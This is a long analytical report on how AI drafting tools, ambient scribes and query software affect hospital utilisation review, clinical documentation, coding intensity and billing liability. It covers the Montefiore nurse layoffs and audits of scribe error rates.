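Acentra Health, which processes claims and manages care for 45 state Medicaid programmes, uses software to draft sections of the letters that tell patients and providers what a reviewer has decided. These letters come from the payer's side, but the nurse who receives a draft is in much the same position as a hospital UR nurse. According to the company's own unpublished figures, the software drafted sections of more than 65,000 letters in the first months of 2024, and the average time a nurse took to complete a letter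 fell from 6 minutes 35 seconds to 3 minutes 28 seconds. Nurses could also rate each draft with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and the thumbs-down rate fell from 0.4% in January to 0.03% in April.

One would expect those numbers if the drafts were excellent, but also if the nurses had stopped looking closely. A nurse who misses an error has no reason to click thumbs down, and one who spots an error may just fix it without clicking.

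Acentra also scored its draft letters directly, and those results are more informative. It compared drafts produced with basic instructions to the model and drafts produced with improved ones. The improved instructions lowered the reading level from nearly eleventh grade to about sixth grade, but raised the score for avoiding invented information only from 4.0 to 4.1 out of 5. A busy nurse may be more willing to approve a letter that reads easily. The company says it also measures how often its software and human evaluators agree when they extract and summarise clinical information. That would be closer to an accuracy test, but it gave no results.

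A hospital's finance director cares most about the denial rate. Xsolis sells GenAI Initial Review, a tool that drafts UR summaries for the nurse to edit. *Citizens Medical Center Reduces Denial Rates by 12%*, a promotional article from Xsolis, credits the tool with a 12% reduction at a single hospital, which began a pilot in May 2025. The company also claims that the tool saves about five minutes per review and that insurers now respond in 12 hours instead of 24.

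These are all a vendor's claims about its own customer, and the article gives neither the denial rates nor the number of cases. If "12%" is a relative drop, it could mean a fall from 10% to 8.8%. Over 1,000 reviews, that is 12 fewer denials, which chance or one insurer's change of policy could explain. The hospital has also expanded its use of Xsolis products since 2018, including physician advisor and denial management services, so it is hard to know how much of any improvement came from the drafting tool.

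Even a large and lasting fall in denials wouldn't show that the summaries were accurate, because errors that make patients look sicker, such as the woman's false 88%, also lower the denial rate.

Xsolis says the nurse verifies, refines and finalises each draft. It also lists as benefits that other clinicians on the case need not read every consultant's note and that insurers spend less time searching charts. The hospital's director of case management says that her UR nurse "trusts" the summaries to give insurers what they need. That trust may be justified, but if the nurse relies on the draft because it is usually good, and the insurer relies on it to avoid opening the chart, nobody may compare the summary with the chart. The nurse may have saved the five minutes by typing less or by reading less, and a time study that recorded which parts of the chart the nurse opened would show which.

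Some newer tools also influence which cases nurses look at. TechTarget's *R1 adds AI utilization management for denial prevention* describes new UR software from R1, a company that manages billing for hospitals. The software estimates, while the patient is still in the hospital, how likely a particular insurer is to deny the stay, so UR staff see the vulnerable cases first instead of working through admissions in order. This is a sensible way to prevent denials, although the article cautions that predicting a denial is not the same as preventing one. But it works poorly for finding errors that favour the hospital, since a false 88% would tend to move the case down the list.

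### Twelve nurses at Montefiore

In all of these examples, a nurse still does the checking. That came into dispute in 2026 at Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx, New York, when the hospital eliminated the posts of 12 UR nurses who covered its three campuses there. Their union, the New York State Nurses Association (NYSNA), says the hospital replaced them with AI software from Datavant, a health data company. Montefiore calls the union's claims "inaccurate and misleading". According to Prism (2026), a news outlet that interviewed one of the nurses, the hospital denies having replaced workers with Datavant and describes the software as a "nonclinical program" that helps with paperwork.

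The dispute began when nurses at Montefiore and two other New York hospital systems went on strike on 12 January. Fortune (2026) reported that nurses at Montefiore and Mount Sinai ratified new three-year contracts on 11 February, after about a month. Several reports say the Montefiore strike lasted 41 days, but that was the length of the strike at NewYork-Presbyterian, the last system to settle.

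When the UR nurses returned, they had to start using Datavant to send patient information to insurers. Marilyn Shuler, who had worked at Montefiore for 39 years and in UR for six, told Prism that she and her colleagues thought it was there to help with the backlog from the strike. Case numbers went back to normal, but the hospital told them to keep using it. On 6 May a union representative told the nurses that the hospital planned to eliminate their posts. The hospital sent letters on 28 May giving 45 days' notice. Bronx Times' *Twelve Montefiore nurses laid off to be replaced by AI* (2026) quotes a letter in which the hospital promised to look for other suitable positions for the nurses. The World Socialist Web Site's *Montefiore moves to eliminate 12 Bronx nursing positions in AI restructuring* (2026) points out that the letter did not guarantee anyone a job, though that outlet is hostile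 to both the hospital and the union.

The notice ran out on 12 July, and TechSpot's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* (2026) reported the next day that the nurses had lost their jobs. Prism also reports that Shuler, one of the nurses, lost her job in early July. But Shuler later wrote in the Bronx Times that the layoffs took effect on 1 September. None of these reports explains the gap. The hospital may have extended the notice period, or the nurses may have stayed on the payroll while it looked for other posts. The safest reading is that the notice expired in July and the layoffs, by Shuler's account, took effect in September.

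It is even less clear what the software does. Ajita Mathew, who has worked as a nurse at Montefiore for 20 years, told reporters that management had said Datavant was not AI. As she understood the plan, "someone is going to be clicking the needed clinicals from the patient's chart", and these would go to the insurer. Nobody had told the nurses whether a nurse or a machine would do this. Datavant describes the product as an AI platform on its website, according to Prism, and the hospital did not address the question when Prism asked.

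Software that only copies pages from the chart can't misquote an oxygen level, but it can choose the wrong pages or leave out the ones that justify the stay. Software that writes a summary can make every kind of error in the pneumonia example.

Shuler's article for the Bronx Times gives the most specific account of who does the work now. She writes that Montefiore replaced the nurses with "two doctors and AI software", and that Datavant claims it will manage insurance denials with AI. The World Socialist Web Site reported that the hospital had earlier declined to say who would take over the work.

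The union also objects to Datavant itself. Ciox Health, which does business as Datavant Group, agreed in May to pay $900,000 to settle a lawsuit over a 2024 email breach. (The Bronx Times gave the sum as $900 million, apparently by mistake.) In NYSNA's *The Bronx Needs Real Nurses, Not AI!* (2026), the union says that Datavant has two partnerships with Palantir, whose software the federal immigration authorities use. Montefiore says the program has no connection to Palantir, and the Bronx Times could not confirm a direct link between the two companies. These privacy concerns don't bear on whether the insurer gets accurate information.

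### What the nurses' contract requires

The union, NYSNA, said the February contracts created "safeguards against artificial intelligence for the first time". It says the layoffs violate Montefiore's contract. The most detailed published wording is in NewYork-Presbyterian's contract, and AJMC (2026), a managed-care news site, describes Montefiore's commitments as nearly identical.

The NewYork-Presbyterian contract allows a nurse who disagrees with an AI recommendation to use her own clinical judgment. If AI "directly causes a diminishment in the current levels of employees", management and the union must "meet and discuss, in good faith" how to avoid the reduction. Schreiber (2026) reports both provisions in *NYSNA pushes through sellout to end nurses' strike at NewYork-Presbyterian Hospital*, another article from the World Socialist Web Site, and argues that the jobs clause provides discussions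 but no concrete protection for jobs.

The wording seems to support that criticism. If Montefiore's clause is the same, the hospital has to talk to the union but doesn't have to keep the nurses. Even the duty to talk applies only if the software is AI and directly caused the job losses, and both points are disputed. This may be why both sides care whether the product counts as AI. The right to use clinical judgment doesn't help much either, because a nurse has to be on the case before she can disagree with the software.

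The union has filed a class-action grievance, a formal complaint under the contract on behalf of the whole group. In it, the union alleges that management failed to consult it before sending the notices, according to *National Day of Action set for Sept. 4 to protest AI takeover* (2026), from the local news site NJTODAY.NET. That complaint would fit a duty to meet and discuss. In July, Shirley Aldebol, who chairs the City Council's labour committee, similarly called on Montefiore to stop the layoffs and hold meaningful discussions about its plans. No ruling has come to light, so the grievance appears unresolved unless the two sides have settled it privately.

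Other nurses are bargaining over AI. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette reported in November that nurses at Allegheny General Hospital had won guardrails on its use in a new contract (*Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars*, 2026).

### Which checks would disappear

According to the union, Montefiore has lost the work UR nurses did in reading charts and referring patients who needed care but didn't fit the criteria. The union says it has also lost their work on denials, which involved rechecking the chart against the insurer's criteria and writing the argument for coverage. Shuler says most of her department's cases were complex and didn't fit a template. Her job also involved discussing medication changes and discharge planning, which she told The Guardian would be difficult for AI to handle, according to TechSpot.

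Her main worry is that if software is used to select which denials to appeal, the complicated ones will be dropped. This is a prediction, and she was one of the people who lost their jobs, but the concern is reasonable. A program that ranks appeals by expected return might well pass over a case that takes hours to argue, even if the patient needs the care.

Montefiore's description of the software, however, suggests that UR nurses may have spent most of their day finding pages and sending them to insurers. If so, software could do much of their work without making any clinical judgments. Two doctors might be enough for the remaining cases, and might decide some of them better than a nurse would. The federal rules probably allow this, since they require doctors on the UR committee but don't require nurses to screen admissions. The hospital has not published anything that shows how much of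 the old job was paperwork.

Either way, two doctors can't read as many charts as 12 nurses did unless the software does much of the reading. They would presumably concentrate on denials and cases the software flags, so they would seldom see a submission that makes a patient look sicker than she is.

Somebody also has to answer for a wrong submission. When a UR nurse prepared it herself, she was responsible. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report from the AI Now Institute, a critic of the AI industry, says hospitals often expect nurses to work with untested AI tools without telling them who is responsible for the tools' errors. At Montefiore, the responsibility might now lie with the two doctors or with whoever clicks on the pages.

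In July Shuler asked the hospital to stop the layoffs, use AI to support the nurses and "keep a licensed nurse on the final review", as quoted by NYSNA. If that nurse opened the chart, this would be a one-tier check. The request is modest, and its value would depend on how many errors one reader catches.

There are no known outcome data from Montefiore. Shuler writes that Datavant has not published how much money its software recovers, and that its competitors claim to recover roughly 1% to 4% of a hospital's revenue. Montefiore should be able to calculate its denial rates, the number of appeals it files and the share it wins, before and after the change. To learn whether its submissions are accurate, it would also have to compare a sample of them with the charts. A fall in appeals could mean that insurers were refusing less care or that the hospital had fewer staff to challenge refusals.

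## Checking diagnoses before the bill is sent

Once an insurer accepts that a patient needed hospital care, the payment depends largely on the diagnoses on the claim. CDI staff check those diagnoses before the bill goes out. Much of this work is asking the doctor questions, and professional rules limit how staff may ask them.

### From the chart to the claim

A CDI specialist compares the diagnoses in the chart with the evidence for them, usually while the patient is still in the hospital. If she finds evidence of a condition that no one has recorded, or a recorded diagnosis that the evidence doesn't support, she sends the treating doctor a query. As an example of an unsupported diagnosis, ACDIS and AHIMA describe a patient whose notes record acute respiratory failure, but who breathes 12 times a minute without effort and has near-normal blood gases on room air.

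The doctor answers in the record. After discharge, a coder converts the doctor's diagnoses into codes, and software uses the codes to assign the stay to a payment group. At some hospitals a second-level reviewer then looks at selected cases before billing.

Under the current guidelines, published in August 2026, a coder may rely on a doctor's answer to a compliant query even if the diagnosis appears nowhere else in the chart, so a single query can change the bill.

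### What a query may say

The guidelines try to stop the person asking from suggesting the answer.

| Part of the query | Acceptable | Not acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Title | "CDI provider query - respiratory status" | "Query for acute hypoxic respiratory failure" |
| Evidence | A heart rate of 120, with its place in the chart | "Tachycardia" (a fast heart rate), if no clinician has written it |
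| Answers | Conditions the findings support, plus "other" | High sodium, for a patient whose sodium is low |
| Layout | Plain text | Bold type, arrows or highlighting on one answer |
| Consequences | No mention | Any reference to payment, quality scores or denials |

CDI staff may ask a yes/no question about a diagnosis already in the record, such as whether pneumonia was present on admission, but they may not use one to introduce a new diagnosis. They may search a patient's old records for diagnoses only if something in the current stay prompts it. They may not keep asking the doctor or her colleagues until they get the answer they want. The answer must come from a clinician who treated the patient during that stay, so a physician advisor who has only read the chart can't supply it.

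A CDI specialist also may not write the diagnosis herself, however obvious it looks. The haemoglobin of 10 g/dL in the earlier example could be due to recent bleeding, long-standing kidney disease or a large volume of intravenous fluid, and these don't all lead to the same code. Choosing between them is a diagnosis, for which the treating provider is legally accountable. The hospital also has a financial interest in the choice.

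The guidelines aren't legally binding, and a query that follows them can still steer the doctor. A multiple-choice query can offer a single diagnosis, as long as the findings support it and there is also an open option such as "other". One published sample resembles the query in the earlier pneumonia case. It describes a patient with severe lung disease who uses oxygen at home, and offers the doctor "chronic respiratory failure" or "other explanation of clinical findings". The doctor can accept the diagnosis with a click but has to write an explanation to reject it.

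Doctors usually agree with queries. About 42% of respondents to the 2025 ACDIS survey put their agreement rate at 91% or higher, and another 25% put it at 81–90%. CDI staff may be asking good questions, or doctors may be clicking the first plausible answer. Of departments with a policy for escalating queries, 44% reported agreement of at least 91%, compared with 22% of those without one. Escalation should make doctors answer more often, but it's less clear why it would make the suggested diagnosis right more often. The difference may hint that doctors feel pressure to agree, but departments with such policies may also be better run in other ways.

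### When software finds the gap

Some AI tools look for missing diagnoses. In RACmonitor's *AI in Healthcare Documentation*, Penny Jefferson, who directs CDI at the University of California Davis Medical Center, describes software that highlights "possible sepsis" or fills in secondary conditions automatically. A specialist who sees such a flag starts with a diagnosis and looks for evidence, instead of starting with the evidence. If the software also shows the flag to the doctor, it counts as a query under the guidelines, and a query title that names an undocumented diagnosis breaks the rules.

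In *CDI's Battle Against AI Hallucinations, Context Errors* (Goar), Glenn Krauss, who runs the consultancy Core-CDI, objects that hospitals let software infer diagnoses when coders and CDI staff may not. ACDIS and AHIMA hold software to the same rules as people. They warn that a tool's settings or training data may tilt it towards diagnoses that pay more, and that hospitals shouldn't assume a vendor's product complies.

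However, they don't require a person to read each AI-drafted query before the doctor receives it. A hospital can audit a selection of queries afterwards. The doctor may then be the only person who sees the query before it affects the bill, and may answer without checking its evidence against the chart.

AI can also write the note that the query depends on. Jay Anders, chief medical officer of Medicomp Systems, told Goar that his doctor used an ambient scribe at a check-up, and the resulting note listed heart disease and a diabetic complication. Anders could spot the errors because he was the patient. He has high blood pressure, but no doctor had ever diagnosed him with heart disease, and nothing in his history explained the mention of diabetes.

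A CDI specialist may struggle to spot a false finding that is worded like a genuine one. UTHealth Houston's *Trust, But Verify!* gives the example of an AI scribe that records a normal heart examination when the doctor neither performed nor discussed one. That entry could help justify a higher charge for the visit.

### A sepsis query built on an invented finding

Suppose a 70-year-old man arrives with a fever and pain when he passes urine. Tests confirm a urinary infection and show a slightly raised creatinine of 1.4 mg/dL. His kidney function was previously normal. He answers every question clearly, but the ambient scribe adds "new confusion since this morning" to the admission note, and the doctor signs it.

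The confusion matters because it could decide whether this man has sepsis under the newer definition, Sepsis-3. An older definition requires only an infection and at least two signs of inflammation, such as a fever and a fast heart rate. Sepsis-3 requires evidence that the infection is damaging organs, which doctors score on a scale covering the lungs, kidneys, brain and other systems. An increase of two points or more counts as sepsis. This man's creatinine gives him one point, and mild confusion would give him the second.

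The hospital uses Sepsis-3. Its query software finds an infection and two signs of organ damage in a patient's record, but no diagnosis of sepsis. It drafts a query with a neutral title, cites each finding and offers three answers: sepsis due to the urinary infection, urinary infection without sepsis, or another explanation. The CDI specialist opens every cited source. The creatinine value is correct and the words about confusion appear in the signed note as quoted, so she sends the query.

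Two days later, after seeing many other patients, the doctor reads it, looks at her own note and chooses sepsis. The coder now has a clear diagnosis from the treating doctor and codes it. The stay moves from the payment group for urinary infections to one for sepsis, which usually pays more.

The only evidence in the chart of the man's true condition is the ward nurses' record that he was "alert and oriented" on every shift, starting an hour after he arrived.

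| Person | What they work from | What could reveal the error |
|---|---|---|
| CDI specialist | Draft query and chart | The nurses' entries, which the query doesn't cite |
| Treating doctor | Query and her own note | Her memory of the patient |
| Coder | Doctors' notes and the answered query | Very little, unless the coder also reads the nursing record |
| Second-level reviewer | Whole chart, after discharge | The nurses' entries |
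| Insurer's auditor | Copy of the chart | The nurses' entries, if the hospital sends them |

The recording would settle the question, but nobody listed in the table routinely listens to it, and it may no longer exist. Some tools don't store recordings or transcripts, according to *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026) by GAO, the agency that audits the federal government for Congress.

Under the ACDIS and AHIMA guidelines, nobody may select or omit findings in a way that could push the doctor towards an answer. A query that follows this rule would quote the note about confusion alongside the nurses' entries, and the doctor would have to explain the conflict. Software that searches only for evidence supporting sepsis would quote the note and leave out the nurses' entries. The specialist can confirm every line of such a query and still miss the conflict, so she also needs to search the chart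 for evidence against the diagnosis.

### Which cases get a second look

Reviewing every chart twice would be expensive, so hospitals select only some for a second review. Common triggers are a death, a stay with no recorded complication or comorbidity, harm the patient may have suffered in the hospital, and a disagreement between the CDI specialist and the coder about the payment group. The role of second-level reviewer seems to be spreading. An adviser to ACDIS's *CDI Week Industry Overview Survey* (2024) noted more second-level reviewers among the respondents than the year before.

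The trigger limits what the reviewer can find. If a chart records no complications, she can only add them. Reviews of deaths also tend to add diagnoses, because a hospital's mortality figures look better if its records show that the patients who died were very ill. Finding unsupported diagnoses requires different triggers, such as a stay whose payment depends on one major complication, or a diagnosis that insurers often deny. Without one of these, the chart of the man with the urinary infection would probably never reach a second-level reviewer.

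Hospitals' choice of measures suggests that missed revenue gets more attention. In a 2022 ACDIS survey of 222 CDI leaders, reported by Newswire, 91% tracked financial impact as a measure of their department's success. The next most common measure, at 68%, was the effect on patients' recorded severity of illness and risk of death. AdventHealth, a hospital group, uses AI to identify the records "with the most to gain from CDI review", according to HealthLeaders, though the gain could be in accuracy as well as money.

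CDI departments work on unsupported diagnoses, but some of that work comes after an insurer has objected. In the 2025 ACDIS survey, 88% of those answering said their programmes review clinical validation denials, in which the insurer argues that the evidence doesn't support a diagnosis.

All of this evidence is indirect, and no study found so far counts the diagnoses that CDI second-level reviewers add and remove. A hospital could test its own selection of cases fairly cheaply by having the same reviewers also check a random sample. Suppose they add a diagnosis in 30 of every 100 selected cases and remove a diagnosis in 2. The difference may simply reflect doctors omitting more diagnoses than they overstate. But if the reviewers added a diagnosis in 10 of 100 random cases and removed a diagnosis in 8, the hospital would know that its triggers were missing most of the unsupported diagnoses.

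### Whether ambient scribes raise the bill

Insurers say that AI has made American patients look sicker on paper. Coding intensity is the usual term for how severe or complex the codes on a claim make a patient or visit appear. The evidence comes from hospital stays and from office visits, which doctors bill on a scale of up to five levels.

*Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful study of visits, though it covers only one health system. It analysed 1.2 million outpatient visits to 1,565 doctors at the University of California San Francisco, of whom 698 adopted a scribe. The study compared the change in each adopter's billing with the change among doctors without a scribe over the same period. It measured billing in relative value units, which Medicare uses to price doctors' services. Adopters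 billed 0.04 more units per visit and 1.81 more per week. The weekly increase is worth about $3,044 a year per doctor at Medicare rates. Insurers did not deny a larger share of adopters' claims.

Adopters also saw 0.8 more patients a week. An ordinary follow-up visit is worth more than one unit, so the extra visits probably account for much of the weekly rise. The doctors chose whether to use a scribe, and the study can't distinguish accurate coding from inflated coding.

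Other estimates are larger. The Peterson Health Technology Institute, a research group, found that one health system gained $1,004 per provider per month, about four times the San Francisco figure (Bruce, 2026, *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs*). *Policy brief* (Dai, Kvedar and Polsky, 2025) cites an 11% rise in doctors' billed work at Riverside Health in Virginia, but that number comes from the scribe's vendor. Vendors advertise such gains to hospitals, which makes it hard for them to deny the gains to insurers. Caroline Pearson, who heads the Peterson institute, told Advisory Board (2026) that investors, insurers and providers all agreed in private that scribes were increasing coding intensity.

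Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* looked at six large health systems that use AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at the two highest levels rose by 7 to 12 percentage points for existing patients and by 12 to 20 points for new ones. But the study had no comparison group, the scribes were in wide use only towards the end of the period, and the rules for choosing a level changed in 2021. The company's earlier research also found a similar rise nationally, with the second-highest code for existing patients going from 38.5% to 45% of visits to doctors' offices between 2018 and 2023. The study is therefore weak evidence of how much of the rise scribes caused.

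For hospital stays, the main evidence comes from insurers. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) used claims from Blue Cross Blue Shield plans. The share of stays coded as complex rose from 46.8% in mid-2022 to 59.8% in early 2025 at the 10% of hospitals with the fastest growth, and from 51.2% to 55.4% at the rest.

They then looked at anaemia from blood loss after childbirth. In hospitals where this diagnosis grew by more than 30%, it rose from 4.0% to 12.3% of maternity stays, while transfusions rose only from 0.8% to 1.2%. That looks suspicious, but doctors treat milder anaemia with iron, so a real case may not involve a transfusion. These hospitals also started well below the others, which recorded the diagnosis in 7.9% of maternity stays, so some of the rise could be these hospitals catching up.

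One insurer audited charts at a hospital system where the anaemia diagnosis had jumped from 2.9% to 23.5% of maternity stays. Fewer than 20% of the audited cases met clinical criteria. If those cases were typical, genuine anaemia would account for at most 4.7% of maternity stays. That is still more than the hospitals had recorded in 2022, so they may have added some real diagnoses they used to miss, along with many more unsupported ones. The insurer picked an extreme example and used its own obstetrician, and nobody has published the number of charts audited.

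None of this shows that AI wrote the diagnoses. Wennberg and colleagues infer its role from timing and from press releases about new software, and their claims data don't show which hospitals used which software. A hospital could also see a jump in recorded cases of this kind of anaemia without any AI if it extended CDI to its maternity ward. RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective* points out that not all CDI departments review maternity cases, and that those that do often record this anaemia.

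A later Blue Cross Blue Shield analysis put the cost of rising coding intensity at $942 million between 2023 and 2025. According to Digital Trends' *There's another reason to scoff at AI*, about 55,000 extra complex cases brought hospitals $653 million, or about $11,800 each. At the hospitals with the fastest growth, more bowel operations counted as complex even though intensive care use, repeat operations and lengths of stay were similar or lower. The $942 million is better understood as an estimate for rising intensity from every cause, although Emerson (2026), in *Hospitals say they're losing the AI billing war*, attributes it to AI-assisted coding.

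Hospitals reply that their patients really are sicker. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) attributes this to an ageing population and the move of simpler cases to outpatient care. The association's measure of how sick hospital patients are rose by about 5% between 2019 and 2024. That could explain a gradual national increase, but it doesn't easily explain why a tenth of hospitals diverged from the rest in three years. The association also cites hospitals' legal duty to code correctly, which gives some reason to expect accurate coding but doesn't show that the coding is accurate.

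The view that scribes produce fuller records has better support. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* summarises a randomised trial in which clinicians' diagnosis codes became more accurate with AI-written notes. Busy doctors leave out long-standing conditions and understate how complicated a decision was, so a more complete note can honestly justify a higher bill. Trilliant's head of research, quoted in TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement*, says the tools follow billing rules better and may also be "pushing the envelope", depending on how they are tuned.

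Both probably happen, and billing totals can't separate them. Dai and colleagues propose random audits that compare the recording with the signed note, which would show whether the extra diagnoses came from the conversation. Hospitals can do this only if they keep the recordings.

Some insurers already lower billing levels automatically. Since October 2025, Cigna has reduced many visits billed at the two highest levels by one level unless the documentation clearly supports the higher one. The hospital association complains that insurers often make such cuts without reading the record. If so, a doctor who writes an accurate note may lose as much as one who writes an inflated note, and careful checking earns her nothing until she appeals.

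### Who answers for an unsupported claim

Whoever submits a claim is responsible for it, even if software wrote the note or suggested the code. Mondaq's *AI In Medical Documentation And Coding* distinguishes two consequences of an incorrect claim. A provider that is overpaid may have to return the money, even if the mistake was innocent. If it acted knowingly, it may also be liable under the False Claims Act, which covers claims on federal money such as Medicare's and allows for triple damages plus penalties. Under the Act, "knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard, so the government doesn't have to prove intent to cheat. Claims to private insurers fall under contracts and other fraud laws.

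In the sepsis example, the hospital would owe Medicare the difference between the two payments. Providers generally have 60 days to report and return an overpayment once they identify it. One invented phrase that a doctor overlooked is unlikely to amount to fraud. The hospital's position would be worse if it had learned from its own audits that the scribe was inventing symptoms and had gone on billing without checking. A hospital that deliberately avoids audits may also be accused of reckless disregard.

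The doctor also faces legal risk of her own, because she bills separately for her services and her signature is on the note. Shryock (2026), in *Your AI scribe is saving you time*, warns that lawyers, auditors and patients are starting to read AI-written notes closely. The False Claims Act also applies to anyone who knowingly *causes* a false claim. This could include a CDI specialist, a coder or a software vendor who knew or recklessly ignored that the diagnosis was unsupported.

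ACDIS and AHIMA say a doctor's answer to a clinical validation query shouldn't by itself count as evidence of fraud or as grounds for taking money back, but they acknowledge that their guidelines don't bind government auditors. An auditor who finds "alert and oriented" charted on every shift can reject a sepsis diagnosis even if the query followed the rules and the doctor answered it in good faith.

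## What goes wrong in AI drafts, and how often

The sepsis case, which depended on one invented symptom, was hypothetical, but researchers who audit ambient scribes regularly find similar errors. Almost all of their audits cover notes from outpatient visits. No comparable audit of AI-drafted UR summaries or CDI queries has been found, so the scribe studies are the nearest evidence for those documents. They also show the kinds of errors that may already be in the chart when a UR nurse or CDI specialist opens it.

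### Kinds of error

The table gives an example of each main kind of error. The omission comes from *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* (Anderson, Mohan and colleagues, 2025), and the others come from *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026).

| Error | What happened at the visit | What the draft recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong word or number | The doctor prescribed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets, four times a day | 500 mg up to four times a day |
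| Lost or added negation | The patient reported inflamed knees, and the doctor found swelling and redness | The patient denied swelling and redness |
| Omission | A pregnant patient said she was allergic to aspirin | Nothing about the allergy |
| Invention | The patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible | An aspirin allergy |
| History written up as examination | A patient discussed a rash by telephone | A description of the rash under "physical examination" |

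The invented aspirin allergy appeared in a note about chest pain. A doctor who believed the allergy was real might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

Recording a patient's history as examination findings can mislead later readers, who take the examination section as a record of what a clinician observed. An insurer may well give those findings more weight than the patient's own account. In another note, a temperature the patient had taken at home was listed among the clinic's measurements, as 13.7°C.

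Some drafts misstate plans. Fox and colleagues found a note that recorded a heart tracing as done in clinic when the patient still had to book it. The most dangerous error that Anderson and colleagues found made a firm plan tentative. In a simulated case of pneumonia with sepsis, the doctor planned to admit the patient immediately and start a named antibiotic. According to the draft, the doctor would consider admission, and would start antibiotics only after confirming an infection. A UR nurse working from that note would struggle to justify an inpatient stay that the patient plainly needed.

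### Which errors a reader can spot

Anyone can spot a few of these errors just by reading the note. A patient who is talking to a doctor cannot have a temperature of 13.7°C, and one note gave a patient's name as "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. A careful reader can also notice when two parts of a note contradict each other, or when a note of a telephone call includes a physical examination.

Most wrong details are plausible, however. A 500 mg dose of paracetamol is ordinary, so only someone who remembers the conversation or has the recording would know that the doctor prescribed up to twice as much. A missing "not" is just as hard to notice. TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows* quotes Rebecca Andrews, a physician at UConn Health, who says that "do" and "don't" are hard to tell apart. The scribe also recorded one of her patients as a vegetarian after the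 patient said she could try to eat more meat for protein.

Omissions are even harder to catch than wrong statements. *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, 2025) argues that a doctor can recognise a wrong statement when she reads it but has to recall a missing one, which may be difficult after she has seen several more patients. A utilisation review nurse wasn't at the visit, so can't recall what the draft left out.

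A recording or transcript would reveal many of these errors, but only if the checker considers the context. In one consultation in the Fox audit, the clinician proposed a thumb splint, immediately took it back and chose a wrist brace. Two scribes recorded the thumb splint. A checker who searched the transcript for "thumb" would find the splint mentioned and might approve the note.

Some facts are missing from the recording. *Ambient scribe in general practice* describes a scribe that often failed to summarise the physical examination because the doctors hadn't said their findings aloud in enough detail, and only the doctor can supply the missing findings.

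AI scribes can also carry interpreters' errors into notes. Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, scripted five visits in Spanish and English with 20 deliberate interpreter errors. The two scribes tested carried 11 and 12 of them into their notes. In one scene the doctor asked about black stools, a possible sign of internal bleeding, and about bright red blood. The interpreter asked only about the red blood, and the patient said no. Both notes recorded that the patient had neither. Someone who played the recording but spoke only English would find nothing wrong, because they would hear the full question and then a "no".

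### Drafts from real visits

Two fairly large audits used real visits, and in both of them doctors rated their own drafts.

The first study took place at the University of California, Davis, whose own staff wrote it up. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) reports that 31 volunteer physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes over two months in 2024 and rated 356 of them. They found omissions in 18% of the rated notes and invented content in 11.5%. In 9.3%, the scribe misused something actually said, for example by listing a spouse's anxiety drug as the patient's. Some notes had more than one problem, and 68% had none.

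The physicians also rated how much harm each error could do if nobody corrected it. They rated 19 notes, or 5.3%, as posing a risk of serious or imminent harm. One of these errors was a diagnosis of diabetes in a patient who didn't have it. If the rated notes were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts contained an error that serious. Inventions were rarer than omissions but more often dangerous. The physicians put 9 of the 41 notes with inventions in the serious range, compared with 7 of the 64 with omissions.

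These figures probably understate the omissions. The physicians worked from memory, typically about four hours after the visit, and couldn't report missing details that they had also forgotten. Most rated fewer than the 20 notes the hospital had asked for, and early volunteers may not be typical of doctors.

Taylor also reports how much the physicians edited the scribe's drafts, using the vendor's data for 960 notes. Of those notes, 14.9% went into the record unedited. In the median note, the physician changed 9% of the words. Editing varied by physician, with one changing an average of 1.9% of the words and another 69.3%.

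The 14.9% of notes left unedited did not necessarily go unchecked, since a doctor may read a good draft closely and change nothing. The size of an edit is also a poor guide to its importance. Restoring a lost "not" in a 450-word note changes about 0.2% of the words, while a doctor who dislikes the scribe's style may rewrite half the note without correcting a fact. Linking the editing data to the physicians' ratings would show whether the unedited notes were the good ones, but the hospital hadn't yet done this.

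The other audit, *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026), describes a three-month pilot at Hawaii Pacific Health, a group of hospitals and clinics, with 79 clinicians and a scribe from the company Abridge. The clinicians rated 494 notes. They gave 86.6% of them one of the top two scores out of five for accuracy, and 82.5% for thoroughness, and said 21.1% needed no editing. The other 13.4% had a middling or poor score for accuracy, and 17.5% had one for thoroughness. These shares are close to what the Davis physicians reported, although a middling score is not quite the same as an error.

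### Drafts from simulated visits

In a simulated visit, researchers know what the patient and doctor said and can run several products on the same conversation.

Biro's team at the hospital group MedStar Health turned recordings of 11 real outpatient visits into scripts. A researcher played the patient and a medical resident played the doctor while one of two commercial AI scribes drafted the note. The residents then checked the 44 drafts and found 127 errors across 31 of them (70%). Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's. The second product more often included information that was true but irrelevant or in the wrong place.

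Anderson and colleagues, mostly at Oregon Health & Science University, tested four commercial scribes and a free one on recordings of 14 acted visits. They listed the key facts of each visit in advance and checked each note against the list. On average, the notes left out or distorted 26.3% of the facts, and omissions accounted for 76.3% of the errors. Each visit produced an average of three errors that could cause moderate or severe harm. The free scribe did much worse than the others, with 46% of the facts wrong or missing, compared with 17% to 23%. Biro is also a co-author of this study, so the two studies aren't fully independent.

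They also compared the transcripts of the four commercial scribes with professional ones. A transcript contained about 14 errors that could have affected the note, but only about a fifth of them did, or fewer than three per visit. The notes averaged 16 errors across all five products, so most errors probably arose when the language model wrote the note, not when the software transcribed the speech. A hospital choosing a scribe would therefore probably learn more from checking its notes than its transcripts.

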